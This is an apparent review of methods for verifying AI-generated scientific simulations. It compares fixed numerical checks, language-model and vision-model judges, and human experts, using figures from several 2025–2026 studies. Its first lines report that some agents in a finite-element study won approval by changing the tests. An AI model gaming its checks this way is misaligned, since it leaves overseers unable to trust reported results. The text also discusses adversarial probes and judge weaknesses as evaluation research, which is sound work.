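The loop also needs a specification and tests that the author can't change, because some agents in the finite-element study won approval by changing the test. A final judge that hasn't seen the earlier exchanges can then catch faults that an earlier judge missed by chance or was persuaded to accept, but not errors that it would also make itself.

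## Do fixed numerical checks do better than a model's judgment?

A fixed check gives the same result however confident the cover note is and however many times an unchanged simulation is resubmitted. Where there is a formula and a known right answer, such as whether mass balances, a fixed check is more reliable than any model described so far. But each check tests only one narrow property, and a person has to decide which properties to test. Few studies have used both fixed checks and a model's judgment on the same simulations, so most of the comparison has to draw on studies that tested only one of them.

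Developers mostly use fixed checks where they can. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, the most credible systems verify results with a deterministic simulator or physics tool instead of the language model.

### What each check can establish

| Check | What the program computes | What a pass leaves open | What a person must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
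| Equation residual | What is left over when the computed values go back into the equation | Whether it was the right equation | The equation and a threshold |
| Conservation | Whether inflow, outflow and storage add up | Wrong coefficients, boundary conditions or grid | A quantity that the system really conserves |
| Bounds | Whether values stay within limits, such as a density above zero | Any wrong value inside the limits | The limits |
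| Symmetry | Whether matching points have matching values | Errors that are themselves symmetric | A symmetry that the true solution has |
| Stability limit | Whether the time step is small enough to stop errors growing | How accurate the stable run is | The formula for the numerical method |
| Error estimate | The difference between grids, scaled by the order of convergence | Whether the program solved the right problem | The grids and the safety factor |

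The stability limit is unusual because a program can test it before the simulation starts. In the heat-equation solver described earlier, each time step multiplies a zigzag of rounding errors by 1 − 4r, so the zigzag shrinks only if r is below one half. At r = 0.6, it grows by 40 per cent at every step.

The right checks depend on the physics. Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, describe a system that simulates how the small crystals, or grains, in copper grow. Large grains absorb small ones, and in two dimensions the number of grains N should follow

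1/N − 1/N₀ = kt

where N₀ is the starting number, t is time and k is a constant at a given temperature. A stage called the Skeptic tests each finished run against laws like this one. Of 25 tasks, 19 ran to completion and showed grain growth, but only 15 also followed the law closely enough and survived the Skeptic's tests. The other four would have been silent failures. For a mixture of iron and chromium that separates into two phases, Manna and colleagues checked that the total composition stayed constant. That test would make no sense for the variables that describe the copper grains, which aren't conserved.

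The grain-growth test mainly measures how straight the line is when 1/N is plotted against time. If the grain boundaries moved twice as fast as specified, the line would be twice as steep but just as straight, so this test alone would miss the error.

### A judge made of programmed tests

The strongest claims for fixed checks come from *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, which Chengshuai Yang published in March 2026. A language model first turns a request into a specification. The judge then applies five gates before anything runs:

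1. **Units.** The quantities in each equation must have consistent units.
2. **Conditions.** The boundary and initial conditions must be complete and compatible.
3. **Well-posedness.** A solution must exist, be the only one, and change only slightly when the data change slightly. This gate also tests whether the numerical method is stable.
4. **Classification.** The specification must describe a recognizable type of problem.
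5. **Cost.** The computer must be able to afford the resolution that the tolerance requires.

A problem that fails a gate goes back for up to three redesigns. In a simulation of burning methane, for example, some reactions are about ten billion times faster than others, so a standard time-stepping method would be unstable. The judge rejects that method, and the system switches to one designed for such problems. After the run, the judge checks the result for conservation, symmetry, physical bounds and false oscillations.

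Twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems that they had already solved themselves. The system solved 64 of the 72 with the judge (89 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 95) and 38 without it (53 per cent):

| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved with the judge | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 | 100% | 78% |
| Standard | 30 | 90% | 57% |
| Research level | 24 | 79% | 29% |

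The well-posedness gate mattered most. Without it, the system solved 50 tasks instead of 64. Removing the audit did not change the number solved, but six more of the solutions had unflagged physical defects.

Part of the gain may come from extra attempts. The fully successful tasks went through an average of 1.4 redesigns, and without the judge nothing would have triggered a redesign. The study also did not test a language model in place of the judge, so it is evidence that fixed checks help, but not that they do better than a model's judgment.

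### Eight unsuccessful tasks and a 1.5 per cent failure rate

Yang also reports that the judge cut silent failures from 42 to 1.5 per cent. That seems to conflict with the eight unsolved tasks, which are 11 per cent of the 72, but most of those eight failures weren't silent:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct and passed the audit | 58 |
| Correct, but the audit raised a flag | 6 |
| Rightly rejected because the problem was ill-posed | 3 |
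| Rejected because the request was ambiguous | 2 |
| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |

In seven of the eight cases, the user learned that there was no answer. In the eighth, the answer was wrong, but the paper marks it as having failed the quality check, so the user may have been alerted then too.

The 1.5 per cent is 2 failures out of 134 cases, which were the 72 tasks, 12 problems used during development and 50 adversarial probes (inputs designed to defeat the judge). Both failures were probes. One involved a column under a load heavy enough to buckle it. In theory the column can stay perfectly straight, but the slightest disturbance makes it bend. The straight solution satisfies the equations, balances the forces and is symmetric, so it passes every check, even though a real column would buckle. The other involved a flow near a critical speed, where the solver settled on the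 wrong one of two possible flows.

The judge's error bound also breaks down near such points. It adds up the error εₖ from each step of the calculation, multiplied by a factor Lₖ for how much later steps amplify it:

total error ≤ Σ Lₖ εₖ

As the load approaches its critical value, the amplification grows without limit, so the bound becomes uninformative. Yang proposes changing the parameters by 5 per cent and flagging any solution that changes drastically, but hasn't implemented this.

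The 50 probes fall into three groups. Twenty were vague or contradictory requests, such as "Solve the wave equation" with no domain or boundary conditions. Another twenty had subtle mathematical problems, and the judge wrongly accepted two of them. The last ten are the best test of the audit, because their results met the error tolerance but were physically wrong, such as negative concentrations. The audit caught seven of these ten (70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 40 to 89 per cent).

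The headline count of two is inconsistent with the three misses. Including the third makes the silent-failure rate 2.2 per cent. The 42 per cent figure is also puzzling, because the published counts imply that without the judge, the system failed silently on about 17 of the 50 probes, a lower rate than on the scientists' ordinary tasks. Both figures depend on how many probes were mixed with the ordinary tasks, so neither predicts how often a user's own simulations will fail.

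The false-alarm rate also depends on how it is calculated. The audit flagged 6 of the 64 correct solutions, or 9 per cent. Yang counts only the one flag that remained after consultation, divides by all 72 tasks, and reports 1.4 per cent.

There are other reasons for caution. The perfect score on the 12 development problems means little because those problems shaped the checks. Yang is the sole founder of the company that develops the system, although an independent coordinator collected the 72 tasks and the outside scientists assessed the results. The paper also gives the underlying model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one place and the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another.

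The most serious limitation is the problem specification, because the language model wrote wrong equations for 4 of the 20 vague requests. The judge caught all four according to one passage, but 75 per cent according to another. It caught them because the units were inconsistent or the parameters were physically impossible. If the model gave a rod a conductivity of 1.1 instead of 1, neither fault would be present, so the judge would certify an accurate solution to the wrong problem.

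### Testing what a model has approved

*LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (Tacke, Busch et al., 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. A constitutive model is a formula for how a material resists being deformed, and it must obey certain physical rules. For example, rotating a piece of rubber without stretching it must not change the energy stored in it. One language-model agent wrote such formulas for rubber, brain tissue and pig skin, and an Inspector agent checked each formula against nine rules. The system exported only the formulas the Inspector approved, and a program then tested them numerically on a wide range of deformations and rotations.

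Adding the Inspector raised the share of exported formulas that passed the numerical tests from 90 to 95 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 47 to 60 per cent with Kimi K2.5. But 40 per cent of the formulas that the Inspector approved in the Kimi system still broke at least one rule it had been asked to check. The Inspector's approval is therefore no substitute for the numerical tests when those can be run.

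The numerical tests are stronger evidence against a formula than for it. If a formula breaks a rule on even one deformation, it is wrong, but a formula that passes on thousands of deformations might still fail on one the program didn't try.

### Fixed tests first, a model for the rest

Some qualities are hard to turn into a test. Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, assess programs that use PETSc, a large library of numerical solvers, and bring in a model only where they have no adequate test. The evaluation has three stages:

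1. Four gates check that the program compiles, runs, handles memory safely and uses the library's basic functions correctly. A program that fails any gate scores zero.
2. Two measurements compare the answer with a reference and time the run.
3. Eight evaluators assess quality. Six use a language model, for questions such as whether the code is readable and whether the solver suits the problem. The other two are fixed checks.

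Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 each attempted six problems three times. Of the 54 programs, 25 failed to compile or run, so the gates eliminated almost half before they reached the model judge.

The accuracy score is e^(−ε/τ), where ε is the relative error and τ is normally 0.001. An error of 0.1 per cent scores 0.37, and one of 0.5 per cent scores less than 0.01. Gemini's code for a set of chemical reactions with very different speeds was clean and well structured, but its tolerances were so loose that the answer was inaccurate. A judge that looked only at code quality might have rated it highly.

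Correctness makes up only 35 per cent of the total score, so a program that runs but gets the answer completely wrong can still score 65 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues use the total for ranking and diagnosis, and also report the score for each category.

Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge changed the total scores of 12 programs by an average of 1.1 points. The judge's ratings make up only about a third of the total, so the judged part changed by closer to 3 points. This is still small, but the researchers have not yet compared the judges' scores with those of PETSc experts.

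### A model for appearance, numbers for physics

*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses both a VLM and fixed checks. Seven models wrote solvers for 168 scenes from computer graphics, such as rising smoke, falling cloth and colliding balls. The VLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked at 20 frames of each animation and scored whether the expected events appeared. A program used the recorded positions, velocities and forces to calculate three to five physical errors, such as how far objects passed through each other. The VLM's judgment and the program's checks count equally towards the final score.

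The two halves sometimes disagreed sharply:

| Scene | Author of the solver | Appearance | Computed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiard balls | GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 out of 100 | 73.7, because the change in momentum didn't match the recorded forces |
| Cloth falling on an edge | Qwen 3.8 Max | Looked like draped cloth | The cloth passed through the obstacle |
| Wind turbine | GPT-5.6 Sol | The rotor barely moved | Perfect score |
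| Arch of loose blocks | GLM-5.3 | The arch collapsed | Almost the same score as an arch that stood |

The turbine got a perfect score because the physical checks compared quantities that should balance, such as the twisting force on the rotor and the change in its rotation. When nothing moves, both sides are close to zero, so every balance holds. None of the checks for the arch tested whether it was still standing.

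The billiards score relies on the solver's own record of the forces, so the mismatch could come from an error in that record instead of in the motion. The score also averages four checks, so failing the momentum check completely lowered it by only 25 points.

Jiang and colleagues describe eight cases where the appearance and physics scores disagree, four in each direction, but don't report how often this happens overall. For rigid bodies, all seven models scored higher on average for appearance than for physics. GPT-5.6 Sol's solvers, for example, averaged 65.5 for appearance and 44.2 for physics. For snow, sand and other complex materials, the average physics scores were higher. A system that used only one kind of check would therefore favour different solvers in different fields.

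The VLM's scores correlated at 0.73 with those of human experts, compared with 0.62 between experts. But the experts saw the same frames as the VLM, so this is evidence only that the VLM can judge appearance.

### Fixed code around a model

In *Reliability by Architecture* (November 2026), Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi went further and used fixed code to build much of the simulation. Their system simulates underground carbon dioxide storage with GEOS, an open-source program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interprets the request and writes the parts of the input file that the system has no rule for. Fixed code calculates whatever follows from a formula, such as the starting pressure at each depth.

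They tried four set-ups, with ten attempts at each of two problems:

| Set-up | Files with valid structure | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With automatic corrections to the structure as well | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With a calculated physical set-up as well | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the third set-up, all ten files for one problem had the wrong starting pressure and temperature. The increase from 0 to 20 accepted simulations is impressive, but the researchers developed the fixed code on these same two problems and counted a simulation as accepted if it passed their own checks.

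When a run fails, Claude can suggest a repair, but for an existing file the fixed code allows only a small local edit and checks it before the next run. The researchers saw the need for these limits when a rewrite of a whole file, meant to remove some warnings, also removed the event that drove the solver. The simulation then finished without taking any time steps. With the limits in place, Claude repaired all three planted faults with one edit each and left unchanged two files that had no faults.

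The study also tested what physical checks miss. One request was to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. Early versions of the system injected 5 or 10 kilograms per second and didn't stop. The higher rate would store 12.5 times the requested amount by day 3,650, but the mass balance check still passed because the amount stored matched the amount injected. The system now also compares the injection rate and dates with the request.

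In another test, the researchers planted seven faults and switched off the checks that normally run before the simulation. Four faults stopped the solver, and the physical checks caught one of the other three. They missed a negative density for the solid rock because the check read the fluid's density. They also missed a sealing layer of rock that was as permeable as the storage layer, because this had not changed the results noticeably by the end of the run. Comparing each layer's permeability with the requested value would catch this fault, but the system's permeability check passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one.

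### What nobody thought to program

The main argument for model judgment is that a fixed check can find only the kinds of fault its programmer anticipated. The turbine, the arch and the permeable seal support this argument. Taverniers and colleagues tested it with 12 pairs of input files. In each pair, one file was sound and the other contradicted an explicit requirement in the request. They chose contradictions that their fixed checks didn't cover, and those checks passed all 24 files. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a critic, identified the contradiction in all 12 faulty files.

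But the critic approved only 1 of the 12 sound files and sent the other 11 to a person. If one file in ten were faulty, about 93 of every 100 would need human review. The researchers had decided in advance to require at least 11 approvals, so they left the critic out of their main system. Its detections still have some value because it named the actual contradiction each time, which a judge objecting at random could not do. Newer models may also raise fewer false alarms than the older one used here.

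Another argument for models is that some simulators expose no equations that a program can read. The verifier for MOOSE files relies on a named object for each term, but the solvers in *WorldSolver* are free-form programs, often hundreds of lines long. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by making every solver record the same physical quantities. If a simulator outputs only images, a fixed check has little data to test, so a VLM or a person has to judge them. A VLM's rejections should then be checked again, because the visual gate in AI CFD Scientist flagged all four of its clean controls.

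Programmers can turn a problem that a model finds into a fixed check, though. Once a VLM has noticed a turbine that barely turns, a programmer can add a minimum rotation speed to the physical checks, so later solvers with the same fault won't get a perfect score.

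## How do model verdicts compare with those of human experts?

When no fixed check applies, a person or a language model has to judge the simulation result. Researchers often test a language model's verdict using an expert's as the standard. But experts often judge simulations by looking at graphs, a practice that specialists in verification and validation have criticized for decades.

### Judging by eye

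*Validation metrics for response histories* (Schwer, 2007) describes how analysts plot a computed curve over a measured one and call the agreement "fair", "good" or "excellent". Critics call this habit the "viewgraph norm", a joking name that combines a projector slide (a viewgraph) with a mathematical measure of the size of a difference (a norm). Schwer accepts that judging by eye can be enough when the viewers are experienced. But clients and licensing groups often see the same chart and may reach quite different conclusions.

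Oberkampf and Trucano (2000), in *Validation Methodology in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, thought graphical comparisons of simulation and experiment inadequate, but conceded that quantifying validation is complicated. Oberkampf and Barone, in *Measures of agreement between computation and experiment*, considered such graphs valuable but essentially qualitative. *Towards Improving the Predictive Capability of Computer Simulations* (2021) gives more specific objections. Judging agreement from a graph is often subjective, and the graph gives little quantitative information about where or when the simulation is less accurate. It may not show which of two simulations is better, and its information doesn't carry over easily to predictions for new conditions. A VLM's pass or fail verdict based on the same graph has all of these problems too.

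Some fields now compare simulations with experiments both by eye and by calculation. *Validation of edge turbulence codes against the TCV-X21 diverted L-mode reference case* (2021), a study of plasma in a fusion device, first compares the simulated and experimental curves by eye. It then divides each difference between them by the uncertainty and combines the results into one number from 0 (agreement) to 1 (disagreement).

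Expert reviewers have also let simulations into leading journals with little evidence of numerical accuracy. In *A Rogue's Gallery of V&V Practice*, a lunch talk at a summer school, Rider (2009) reviewed recent articles and found several with no error estimate for either the simulation or the experiment. The strongest evidence in one *Science* article was that its picture resembled photographs of the sun. The simulations may have been accurate, but readers had no way to tell. The editorial policies of *Physics of Fluids*, the *Journal of Fluid Mechanics* and *Physical Review Letters* didn't mention numerical accuracy, which left the matter to editors and reviewers. The *Journal of Fluids Engineering* refused any paper that failed to test its numerical error systematically. Rider didn't claim to have surveyed the literature.

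In *Image Analysis*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Aida (2021) warned that asking AI to grade the similarity of two images could be "an artificial version of the viewgraph norm", and preferred simple formulas that people can understand. But the formulas also failed in Aida's tests. All three rated a picture with text written across it as closer to the original than one with 3 per cent of its pixels changed at random. One of them, the correlation coefficient, gave a perfect score to a picture that was 20 per cent too bright everywhere. It would do the same for the rod with a conductivity of 1.1, because that error divides every temperature by the same number. Aida concluded that expert judgment is still relevant.

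Some evidence also supports judging simulations by eye. *Spot the Difference* (2019) had many people compare pictures from simulations of a breaking dam, run at different resolutions. The usual test, which compares measurements at four points, was inconclusive, but the viewers' combined votes ranked the simulations correctly by resolution. The votes also ranked simulations of a rising plume correctly, although the differences were barely noticeable. However, ranking results is easier than deciding whether a single one is acceptable, and higher resolution doesn't correct wrong equations.

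### How much experts disagree

Few studies have measured how well people judge by eye. Braun, Chang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Beware of Validation by Eye* that nobody had quantified how well visual checking works even for the very common case of a straight line through a scatterplot.

Schwer made a small test with simulation experts. Eleven of them looked at five pairs of velocity curves and rated the agreement in each pair from 0 (poor) to 1 (good). Schwer also calculated the agreement with a formula by Sprague and Geers, which treats errors in size and timing separately. If m is the measured curve and c the computed one, then

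M = √(∫c² dt / ∫m² dt) − 1

P = (1/π) arccos(∫mc dt / √(∫m² dt · ∫c² dt))

C = √(M² + P²)

M is the error in size, P the error in timing and C the combined error. The last column of the table gives 1 − C, so that a high number means good agreement, as it does for the experts:

| Pair | Lowest expert | Average expert | Highest expert | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
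| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

With a pass mark of 0.7, nine experts would have accepted pair 3 and two would have rejected it. One expert gave the lowest or joint-lowest rating on all five pairs, so some of the spread comes from strictness rather than from what the experts saw. The experts' average rating was much steadier than their individual ratings, and the formula's score was within one standard deviation of that average for every pair.

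Schwer calls the evidence anecdotal. Both curves in each pair were measurements, many of them from repeated tests, so there was no faulty simulation to find. The experts had also already seen a calculated comparison of the same data.

Using a formula also requires judgment, because someone has to decide how much error to accept. Schwer quotes Geers's rule of thumb that a combined error below about 20 per cent is really good and one above 30 to 40 per cent is rather poor. The rod with a conductivity of 1.1 has a combined error of 9 per cent, so it would count as really good.

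Experts also differ when they build simulations. Schwer describes three organizations that predicted how fast the ground would move near an energetic source before they had seen the measurement. All three predicted too much motion, with combined errors of 29, 47 and 61 per cent. They used different programs, grids and descriptions of the ground, so the spread reflects many modelling choices, and it comes from a single event.

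This evidence includes no detection rate or false-alarm rate for experts, only individual cases with mixed results. A physicist noticed the cooling error in the cosmic microwave background solver that the review agents had missed, but people also wrote the sign errors in the MOOSE reference files.

### Four studies with people and models side by side

Several recent studies had people and models judge the same pictures. *ASTROVISBENCH* (Joseph, Husain and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write code for astronomy plots, such as charts of the colour and brightness of stars. Five professional astronomers and a VLM sorted the plots into three categories: no error, a minor error that a small change would fix, and a major error that conveys very different information. Both the astronomers and the VLM had the correct plot and its code for comparison.

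*SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures that AI agents make from scientific data, such as streamlines through a flow or surfaces inside a scanned object. Twelve visualization experts scored the pictures from 0 to 10 on criteria that specialists had written for each task. Three models received the same material as the experts, including the correct picture, and each scored the agents' pictures five times.

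The items judged in *InteractScience* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) come closest to simulations. Models wrote web pages that demonstrate a scientific idea, such as a block sliding down a slope, with sliders and buttons to change the conditions. The judge compared a screenshot of the page with one from the original demonstration and worked through a checklist. Human experts scored 30 of these pages, but the paper doesn't report how many experts there were or how well they agreed with each other.

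*VISJUDGE-BENCH* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the study least related to simulation. It collected 3,090 charts and dashboards from the web and had people rate qualities such as readability, colour and layout from 1 to 5. The paper calls these expert ratings, but 603 crowdworkers gave the original scores, and three people with visualization experience then reviewed the scores and settled disagreements.

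| Study | Sample | Answer key | Judge | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | 30 plotting tasks | Correct plot and code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 |
| Ai and colleagues | 21 cases, 65 ratings | Correct picture and criteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 outputs | Correct picture and checklist | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 |
| Xie and colleagues | 648 charts | None | GPT-5 | 0.43 |

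The first and third figures are rank correlations, and the other two are ordinary ones.

### Is a correlation of 0.8 as good as an expert?

The five astronomers agreed only moderately with one another. Their kappa on the error categories was 0.53, and the average rank correlation between two of them was 0.69. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the average of all five was 0.82. This higher figure may not mean that the model did better than the astronomers, because individual quirks partly cancel in an average, which makes it a steadier target than one person.

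A fairer question is how well one more astronomer would have matched that average. If two experts have a correlation of r, another expert of the same kind should correlate with the average of m experts at about

r √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r))

With r = 0.69 and m = 5, this is 0.80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore agreed with the group about as well as another astronomer would. The comparison is slightly biased in its favor, because Joseph and colleagues chose it as the best of five models on the same 30 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, reached only 0.72.

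The experts in the study by Ai and colleagues agreed at a similar level, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for scores) of 0.67. The researchers removed the two experts who differed most from the rest, which raised alpha to 0.72, and compared the models with the average of the other ten. By the same formula, another expert like those ten would have a correlation of about 0.83 with their average. The three models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.81, so they predicted the average slightly less well than such an expert would.

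Removing the outlying experts is reasonable if they were careless, but they may have noticed something the others missed. The published scores can't show which is true, because the experts' average is the standard.

A high correlation can also hide a difference in strictness. If a judge gives every item two points more than the experts do, the correlation is a perfect 1, but many bad items will pass. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the average human rating was 3.13 out of 5, while GPT-5 averaged 3.36 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.87. People gave one chaotic treemap 1.67, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 3.08 and praised its spatial organization. In the study by Ai and colleagues, the best model's scores differed from the experts' average by about 1.5 points out of 10, which is close enough to rank groups of agents but not to decide a borderline case.

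### How much the answer key helps

Chen and colleagues measured how the judge's agreement with experts depends on what it receives:

| What the judge received | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Screenshot, correct picture and checklist | 0.88 |
| Screenshot and checklist | 0.82 |
| Screenshot only | 0.74 |
| Screenshot and correct picture | 0.38 |
| Program code only | 0.14 |

Showing the judge the correct picture without a checklist made its verdicts worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge then relied on overall resemblance and favoured pages that looked plausible but had the science wrong. In one example, a page showing a mass on a spring scored high on an automatic measure of similarity to the original, but the spring was drawn incorrectly. With the checklist, the judge gave that page only 32 out of 100.

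These results are encouraging for new simulations, which have no correct picture, because a user can still write a checklist from the specification. But the sample has only 30 outputs. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.88, and from 0.66 to 0.91 for the correlation of 0.82, so the benefit of adding the correct picture to the checklist is uncertain. The published significance levels are also wrong for a sample of this size. The paper reports a probability of about three in a million for the correlation of 0.14, but 30 random pairs would produce a correlation at least that strong almost half the time.

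The checklists were also better than most users could write. A model wrote them using the original demonstration as a guide, and people reviewed them, so they gave the judge a description of what a correct page should show. Someone simulating an unfamiliar flow may not know what to put in a checklist, such as where the flow should separate from the wall.

The 0.74 for the screenshot alone is weak evidence that a judge can do without an answer key, because many of these pages were visibly broken. Chen and colleagues inspected 90 outputs from three models and found rendering failures or other basic errors in 42 per cent. A judge can score well on such a mixture by separating broken pages from working ones. Judging 30 smooth temperature maps, half of them with the wrong conductivity, would be much harder.

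Agreement was much lower when the models had no answer key and no such obvious failures to rely on. In the study by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5's correlation of 0.43 fell to 0.26 on whether the chart represents its values faithfully. Chart design depends more on taste than physics does, which probably lowers the figure. Ai and colleagues found that models agreed with experts most on explicit visual criteria, such as whether a structure had the right colour, and less when the task required interpretation.

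### Agreement is not correctness

All four studies measure whether a model predicts human opinion. Agreement with people is evidence of accuracy if the people are right, but these studies mostly can't show whether the people were right. Xie and colleagues had no underlying data for their charts, so a bar chart with the wrong numbers could get full marks for fidelity as long as its axis started at zero and its bars matched the printed values.

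They also trained small models on the human ratings. The best model's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.69, well above GPT-5's, and its feedback improved the charts that other models drew. Because the training taught it what people approve of, it would also have taught it to overlook any error those people habitually missed.

A page can also look right but not work properly. Chen and colleagues ran programmed tests of whether each slider and button on a page did what it should, and compared the results with the VLM's scores for the screenshots. Across 143 problems, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 for pages by GPT-5 and 0.06 for pages by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The VLM may have judged the screenshots correctly, but its scores were a very poor guide to whether the controls worked. Joseph and colleagues avoided this problem by having a program check the code's calculated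 values against the correct ones and having the VLM judge only the plots.

Chen and colleagues also inspected 200 of the judge's decisions and considered fewer than 5 per cent of them wrong. This comes closer to measuring correctness, although they don't separate missed errors from false alarms. The mistakes included misreading axis values, penalizing valid layouts, and misjudging moving scenes from a still picture. Misread axes are the most worrying for simulations, since the axis labels may be the only visible sign of a wrong coefficient.

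### Cost, consistency and responsibility

Models are far cheaper than human experts. Chen and colleagues paid $8 to $10 for 597 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about one and a half cents each. None of the four studies gives the cost of the experts' time, but Joseph and colleagues report six hours of group discussion with their astronomers, plus the time each astronomer spent marking plots alone.

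Models also look more consistent than experts, with Ai and colleagues reporting an alpha of 0.82 for the models and 0.67 for the experts. But the model figure covers 15 sets of scores, five from each of three models, so 30 of the 105 possible pairs compare a model with itself. The experts scored everything once, so their consistency with themselves is unknown. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, because they often share mistakes.

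Repeated scores from the same model varied little. Their average standard deviation was 0.3 points out of 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4 for GPT-5.2 and 0.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ai and colleagues divide these figures by 11 and subtract the results from one to get stability scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because a judge that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would still get about 0.7.

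The researchers also reworded the criteria and the scale, changed the order of the pictures and hid the correct one. They conclude that the judges are robust to these changes, but the table of stability scores is labelled as covering only five repeated trials, so it is unclear how much each change affected the scores. Hiding the correct picture is the change that matters most for new simulations.

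Responsibility is harder to measure. Oberkampf and Trucano point out that simulations influence public policy, safety procedures and decisions about legal liability. A regulator can question the engineer who approved a simulation and hold them responsible. A model can explain its verdict but can't be held responsible if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues warn against treating their scores as proof of scientific correctness and want an expert to review any generated demonstration before students use it. Ai and colleagues describe LLM judges as scalable approximations of expert evaluation, not replacements for it.

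### The missing comparison

None of these studies gives experts and models the same set of sound and faulty simulations and counts the faults each group catches. InteractScience comes closest, because both people and a model scored web pages that contained real scientific errors. But it reports a correlation between their scores, not a detection rate. The expert who audited 20 explanations for Solver2System was checking another model's grading and didn't have to find the faults unaided.

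A direct comparison would use simulations whose correct results the organizers know. Some would be sound, and others would have real or planted faults in the physics, the grid or the boundary conditions. Experts and models would receive the same specification, files and plots, without knowing how many cases were faulty. They would accept or reject each case and name any fault they found. The experts should be free to work as they normally do, including doing extra runs, and the models should have the same option.

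The test would need to be fairly large. If experts caught 80 per cent of the faults and a model caught 90 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require about 200 faulty cases for the experts and another 200 for the model, or fewer if both judged the same cases. At ten minutes a case, one expert would need about 33 hours to judge 200 faulty cases, plus time for the sound ones. Ten experts could share the work, but differences in strictness like those in Schwer's test would then affect the results, so some cases should go to all ten.

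Such a test would also show whether experts and models miss the same faults. If they mostly do, a model's review adds little to an expert's.
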